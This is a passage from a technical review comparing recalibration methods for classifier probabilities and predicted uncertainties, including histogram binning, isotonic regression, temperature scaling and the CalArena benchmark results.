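Pernot recommends centred isotonic regression, which avoids most of these ties. Analysts could also break the ties by the original predicted uncertainty, which gives the same bins every time and doesn't depend on the errors. Or they could treat each large group as its own evaluation bin, as they can with the output values of histogram binning.

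### When a few predicted errors are very large

Predicted uncertainties are often skewed, with small error bars for most cases and very large ones for a few. This creates a problem similar to the one with rare positive cases. The top equal-mass bin covers a wide range of error bars, and one multiplier may not suit all of them.

The result then depends on how the program computes the multiplier. One version divides the root-mean-square error in the bin by the square root of the mean predicted variance. The other uses the mean squared z-score, as above. The two agree if all error bars in the bin are equal but can differ greatly otherwise.

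Suppose 99 of the 100 cases in a bin have an error bar of 0.1 and a root-mean-square error of 0.15. The last case has an error bar of 2 and an error of 1. That case dominates the mean predicted variance, so the first version gives a multiplier of $0.1797/0.2234 \approx 0.80$ and shrinks the other 99 error bars, which are already too narrow. The mean squared z-score is 2.23, which gives a multiplier of 1.49, close to the 1.5 that would correct those 99 error bars.

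Very small error bars can distort the multiplier more in the z-score version. If 99 cases have a mean squared z-score of 1 and a hundredth has an error of 0.15 with an error bar of 0.01, that last case has a squared z-score of 225 and raises the multiplier from 1 to 1.8.

Pernot (2024), in *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions*, tested both statistics on simulated data with the kinds of skew found in nine published datasets. Each simulation had 5,000 cases with perfectly calibrated error bars. With heavy tails, the comparison of mean squared error and mean variance was biased toward making the error bars look too wide. The mean squared z-score remained accurate except when the z-scores themselves had extremely heavy tails.

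Sorting cases into narrow bins by predicted uncertainty makes the error bars within each bin more alike, which reduces the first problem but does not help with extreme errors. In a bin of 250 calibrated cases, one error 20 times as large as its error bar raises the multiplier to 1.6, which widens every error bar in the bin by 60%. In a single bin of 10,000 cases, the same error would raise the multiplier only to 1.02. Pernot thinks heavy tails very likely also affect recalibration methods based on these statistics. Computing each bin's multiplier with and without its largest error shows how much it depends on that one case.

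An analyst who needs intervals rather than standard deviations can use a quantile instead of a mean. *Clinical Measurements with Calibrated Instance-Dependent Confidence Interval* (Nizhar, Frenkel and Goldberger, 2026) combines a predicted variance with conformal prediction, which sets the width of an interval from errors on calibration data. In its basic form, this method finds the multiplier that makes 90% of the calibration errors fall within the scaled error bars, with a small allowance for the finite sample. One huge error barely changes the multiplier, but the multiplier is fitted for 90% intervals and may be wrong for 50% or 99% intervals.

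## What comparisons of the methods have found

In the best-known early comparison of recalibrators for neural networks, Guo and colleagues (2017) recalibrated 19 combinations of network and dataset, 15 with images and four with text. They measured top-label ECE with 15 equal-width evaluation bins. The table shows some of the results in per cent, with averages over all 19 tests in the last row.

| Test | Classes | Calibration cases | Raw scores | Histogram binning | Isotonic regression | Temperature scaling |
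|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 10 | 5,000 | 4.60 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 100 | 5,000 | 16.53 | 2.66 | 4.99 | 1.26 |
| CIFAR-100, LeNet | 100 | 5,000 | 4.85 | 6.48 | 2.35 | 2.02 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 1,000 | 25,000 | 5.48 | 4.36 | 4.77 | 1.86 |
| Car photographs, ResNet-50 | 196 | 4,020 | 4.30 | 1.74 | 4.29 | 2.35 |
| News articles by topic | 20 | 2,259 | 8.02 | 3.60 | 5.52 | 4.11 |
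| Film reviews in five grades | 5 | 1,101 | 6.71 | 2.09 | 1.65 | 2.56 |
| Average of all 19 | | | 6.68 | 2.41 | 3.00 | 1.51 |

Of these three methods, temperature scaling had the lowest ECE in 13 tests, histogram binning in four and isotonic regression in two. Guo and colleagues' table shows another method doing better on some image sets, such as the car photographs, although they write that temperature scaling beat every other method on images. All three methods raised the ECE on a set of Reuters news articles, where it was only 0.85% before recalibration.

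Histogram binning had a lower ECE than isotonic regression in 15 of the 19 tests. Guo and colleagues took this as further evidence that simple corrections work best. They also noted that the binning methods tend to change the predicted class and lower accuracy. A ranking by ECE does not reflect this loss of accuracy.

### Ranking by improvement in the Brier score

In CalArena, a benchmark from May 2026, Berta and colleagues rank recalibrators by how much they improve the Brier score on test data:

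$$\Phi = \text{Brier score before} - \text{Brier score after}$$

Since a recalibrator cannot add sharpness, a positive $\Phi$ always means better calibration. A negative $\Phi$ means that the recalibrator lost more sharpness than it gained in calibration, or that it made calibration worse.

In the earlier example of 100 patients, $\Phi$ differs between two corrections that both have an ECE of zero. Correcting the second model's two scores gives a $\Phi$ of 0.01, while replacing them with the base rate gives −0.03.

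In their January 2026 study, Manokhin and Grønhaug compared 21 classifiers, including a constant forecast, which had the best average rank on a calibration measure based on ECE.

The criterion doesn't separate the two terms, so a poor result could come from lost sharpness or from bad bin values. It also gives little weight to errors on rare classes.

### CalArena's tests with two classes

CalArena contains 1,791 experiments, each pairing a trained model with a dataset. Of these, 1,750 use tabular data and 41 use image networks. The tabular predictions come from two public collections, TabRepo and TabArena. TabRepo covers older models, mostly tree ensembles, and TabArena covers newer ones, including networks pretrained on many tables.

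Berta and colleagues tested 19 recalibrators on two-class problems and compared them with the uncorrected scores. The recalibrators included the methods described above and spline calibration, which fits a smooth curve with a penalty for bending. The table gives the average improvement in the Brier score, multiplied by 100. The last two columns give ranks out of 20 on TabRepo.

| Method | TabRepo | TabArena | Images | Brier rank | ECE rank |
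|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic scaling | 0.36 | 0.25 | 3.21 | 1 | 13 |
| Spline calibration | 0.35 | 0.22 | 2.85 | 2 | 11 |
| Beta calibration | 0.34 | 0.25 | 3.17 | 4 | 12 |
| Platt scaling on logits | 0.30 | 0.25 | 3.39 | 6 | 17 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.24 | 0.14 | 2.81 | 11 | 18 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.23 | 0.15 | 3.02 | 12 | 5 |
| BBQ | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.69 | 15 | 2 |
| Equal-width binning | 0.08 | −0.02 | 0.36 | 16 | 4 |
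| No recalibration | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 20 |
| Scaling-binning | −0.32 | −0.25 | 2.84 | 19 | 3 |
| Equal-mass binning | −0.44 | −0.30 | 2.60 | 20 | 1 |

Equal-mass binning ranked first on 15-bin ECE but last on the Brier score. On TabArena, the same four binning methods had the four best ECE results, but three of them had a worse Brier score than no recalibration. Much of this contrast arises because binning reduces sharpness, which worsens the Brier score but not the ECE. The ECE is also less noisy after binning, because ten output values can fill at most ten of the 15 evaluation bins.

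Berta and colleagues also used the measure from Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues, which tracks a running total and needs no bins, and found that both versions of histogram binning made the TabRepo models worse. The treatment of tied scores may partly explain this. Ordinary isotonic regression also did slightly worse than no recalibration, while the centred version, which has far fewer ties, ranked second.

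The gains on tabular data vary so much between datasets that the 95% interval for every method's average gain includes zero. Berta and colleagues therefore rely mainly on the winrate, the average share of rival methods that a method beats on the same experiment. On TabRepo, the highest winrate was only about 0.6, compared with about 0.5 for no recalibration. Equal-width binning had a small average gain but a lower winrate than the uncorrected scores, which suggests that it helped a few badly calibrated models and slightly harmed many others.

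On TabArena, quadratic scaling, beta calibration and splines all had winrates above 0.7. On images, the uncorrected networks had winrates below 0.2, so almost any recalibrator was better than none. Platt scaling did well on images only when fitted to the logits, which improved the Brier score by 0.034, compared with 0.011 when it was fitted to the scores.

Berta and colleagues conclude that smooth corrections beat binning, citing as evidence that centred isotonic regression outperformed the ordinary version. It did so in both tabular collections, but in the two-class image tests ordinary isotonic regression had the larger average gain, 0.030 against 0.026.

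The ranking changes again with log loss. Centred isotonic regression ranked fifth on TabRepo by Brier score but 19th by log loss, because it can still output 0 or 1.

### More than two classes

For problems with more than two classes, Berta and colleagues applied the binning methods one-vs-rest and renormalised the results. The table again gives the average improvement in the Brier score, multiplied by 100. A dash means the method was too slow for ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

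| Method | TabRepo | TabArena | Images | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured matrix scaling | 0.63 | 0.02 | 5.17 | – |
| Structured vector scaling | 0.52 | 0.02 | 4.80 | 0.33 |
| Spline calibration | 0.52 | 0.03 | 4.39 | – |
| Temperature scaling | 0.41 | −0.02 | 4.09 | 0.32 |
| Ensemble temperature scaling | 0.42 | 0.00 | 4.06 | 0.42 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.45 | −0.06 | 4.16 | −1.46 |
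| Equal-width binning | −0.13 | −0.42 | 0.29 | −11.04 |
| Equal-mass binning | −4.39 | −1.81 | −5.10 | −65.06 |

On ImageNet, equal-mass binning lowered accuracy by 74 percentage points, for the reason Patel and colleagues showed in their test. It still reduced top-label ECE by 2.8 points, nearly as much as temperature scaling, which reduced it by 3.2 points and left accuracy unchanged.

Structured matrix scaling won most clearly on the image datasets, with a win rate of almost 0.95. It did better against splines as the number of classes grew. On TabRepo datasets with three classes, splines beat it more often than not, but it won more often than splines once the comparison included datasets with four, five and six classes.

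Flexible methods did well only with suitable restrictions. Matrix scaling without a penalty worsened the image networks' Brier score by 0.10, while the structured version, which has the same number of parameters, improved it by 0.05. Berta and colleagues also tried general-purpose tree ensembles as recalibrators, and these usually did worse than dedicated methods. One of them, CatBoost, did better on TabRepo's two-class problems when its trees were shallower and the corrected probability was required to rise with the score.

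### What CalArena leaves open

Every method ran with fixed settings, and both versions of histogram binning started with ten bins regardless of the calibration set's size. The cube-root rule gives ten bins for about 1,000 cases. A different bin count might have helped, though BBQ, which averages over many bin counts, gained little on the tabular data.

Berta and colleagues did not test I-Max, which kept nearly all of the accuracy in Patel and colleagues' ImageNet test. CalArena therefore shows how standard bin edges fail with many classes, but not whether better edges would make binning competitive. It also omits Arad and Rosset's methods, for which Berta and colleagues found no code online.

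There are few image tests, and the 13 with two classes use only three datasets. Five of those 13 use CIFAR-10 networks, with the ten classes merged into animals and machines.

Some of the winning methods, quadratic scaling and the two structured methods, come from the same team, Berta and colleagues, who had already tested them on TabRepo. These methods also did well on TabArena and on images, so their success is less likely to be specific to TabRepo. The data and code are public.

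### Weak and strong tabular models

Manokhin and Grønhaug also used two-class datasets from TabArena, but their classifiers ranged from naive Bayes to recent pretrained networks. They tested five recalibrators but left out histogram binning and temperature scaling. Beta calibration reduced log loss by 13.7% on average, almost as much as Venn-Abers prediction. It helped in 67% of cases, slightly more often than Venn-Abers, while Platt scaling helped in only half.

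The gains in Brier score were smaller, at 4.1% for Venn-Abers prediction, 3.9% for beta calibration and 3.7% for isotonic regression. Each helped in only 52 to 58% of cases.

In CalArena's TabArena tests, Venn-Abers prediction ranked only seventh by log loss and ninth by Brier score. The choice of models probably explains much of the difference from Manokhin and Grønhaug's results. Berta and colleagues included only highly rated models, while Manokhin and Grønhaug included several that sometimes give the true class a probability near zero. Venn-Abers prediction corrects such extreme values well, and a few large corrections can account for most of an average change in log loss.

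CalArena also compares the same trained model before and after recalibration, whereas Manokhin and Grønhaug's recalibrated models had less training data than the originals.

### Changing conditions

Virdee's *Condition-Stratified Robustness Analysis of Post-Hoc Calibration Methods for Probabilistic Classifiers* (July 2026) compared temperature scaling with isotonic regression under four conditions within one dataset. A negative change in the Brier score is an improvement.

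| Condition | Brier change, temperature | Brier change, isotonic | Slope, temperature | Slope, isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | −0.0002 | +0.0267 | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| C2 | −0.0030 | +0.0558 | 0.79 | 0.17 |
| C3 | −0.0052 | −0.0037 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| C4 | −0.0074 | +0.0405 | 0.90 | 0.22 |

The calibration slope comes from a logistic regression of the outcomes on the corrected log-odds. It is 1 for a calibrated model and below 1 if the probabilities are too extreme. Isotonic regression looks far worse on this measure, but some of its probabilities are exactly 0 or 1. Their log-odds are infinite, so the slope depends heavily on how the program clips these probabilities.

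The rise of 0.056 in the Brier score is harder to dismiss. Fitting ten bins to only 100 evenly spread cases would add about 0.017 through chance errors. Isotonic regression was probably fitted to a tiny calibration set here, or the test cases differed from the calibration cases.

Virdee does not describe the four conditions, so the study can't show how either method responds to class imbalance. The Brier and slope results also have no confidence intervals. At most, they support the known point that isotonic regression is less stable than scaling with a single temperature.

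### Guarantees for image segmentation

Binning did much better in a November 2026 study of segmentation, the task of predicting whether each pixel belongs to an object. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* compares equal-mass binning with six other recalibrators on nine datasets, including images of skin lesions, street scenes and pets.

Each pixel counts as a calibration case, so 50 images of 256 by 256 pixels supply about 3.3 million. But neighbouring pixels tend to have the same label, which breaks the independence that Gupta and Ramdas's bound requires. The new bound corrects for this. For small errors, the chance that a bin with $m$ pixels is off by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most about

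$$2\exp\!\left(-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2S}\right), \qquad S = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m} q_i R_i^2$$

Here $q_i$ is the largest possible variance of pixel $i$'s label given the pixels before it, and $R_i$ is the total influence of that label on itself and on later pixels. If the pixels are independent, every $R_i$ is 1, and the formula with $q_i = 0.25$ reduces to Hoeffding's inequality.

If every $R_i$ is 30 and the 50 images fill ten bins, each bin holds about 328,000 pixels, but these count in the bound as only $328{,}000/30^2 \approx 364$ independent ones. With a 10% chance that the bound fails, the limit for the worst bin is about 0.085. The limit would be 0.003 if the pixels were independent.

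In the tests, only binning could keep the error in every bin below 0.1 with more than 90% probability, which meant succeeding in all five random splits. Isotonic regression, beta calibration and Platt scaling did about as well as binning on most datasets when measured by the error for a typical pixel. Judging by the worst bin favours equal-mass bins because none of them is nearly empty, as Gupta and Ramdas had found with credit records.

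The guarantee is only approximate in practice. The program has to estimate the influence between pixels with another neural network, and the proof assumes that once a pixel's bin is known, the bins of other pixels give no further information about its label.

Binning also changed some of the predicted outlines. On images of intestinal polyps, the Dice score, which measures the overlap between the predicted and true object, fell by 9.1% with ten bins and 0.9% with 30. On thyroid scans, however, it fell by 3.4% with ten bins and 14.2% with 30. Isotonic regression never lowered the score by more than 0.8%.

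### Language models

CalArena includes no language models. Berta and colleagues point out that predicting the next word fragment involves so many classes that only a few recalibrators are usable. Recalibrating confidence in a whole answer is easier, because the answer is either right or wrong, so any two-class recalibrator applies.

*Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares temperature scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning on a robot fetching task. A vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text, picks out the object that a person has asked the robot to fetch. A program then uses labelled cases with similar pictures and requests to estimate the chance that the choice is right, giving more weight to closer cases. Each of the three methods is used to recalibrate this estimate.

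This setup provides little evidence about a language model's own scores, because the recalibrator corrects an estimate made outside the model. Zhang and colleagues also use the same labelled cases for the estimate and for recalibration. Unless the program excludes each case from its own neighbourhood, the estimates will look more accurate on the calibration set than on new requests.

### Why the results disagree

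The choice of metric explains part of the disagreement over histogram binning and isotonic regression. Guo and colleagues favoured histogram binning based on ECE, while isotonic regression had the better average Brier score in all seven parts of CalArena. But on CalArena's image datasets with more than two classes, isotonic regression also reduced ECE more, by 7.3 points against 6.7 for equal-mass binning and 5.1 for equal-width binning. Differences in the networks or bin settings could account for the rest of the disagreement.

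How much recalibration can help depends on the base model. On TabArena's two-class problems, the best recalibrators improved the Brier score by 0.0025. In the earlier example with 1,000 evenly spread calibration cases, using ten bins raised the score by about the same amount through chance errors and lost sharpness. Binning can therefore cancel the whole benefit of recalibrating a strong tabular model. Recalibration could improve the two-class image networks' scores by up to 0.035, so even equal-mass binning improved them considerably.

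A larger calibration set reduces chance errors but does not restore the sharpness lost by using a fixed number of bins. Binning did well in the segmentation study because each bin had so many pixels, even after correcting for their similarity, and because the study judged methods only by calibration error.

One-vs-rest binning needs positive cases for every class, so the number of classes affects how well it works. In Guo and colleagues' tests, the calibration sets had about 500 images per class for CIFAR-10, 50 for CIFAR-100 and 25 for ImageNet. Histogram binning reduced average ECE by 80%, 71% and 24% on these datasets, while temperature scaling reduced it by 83%, 87% and 67%.
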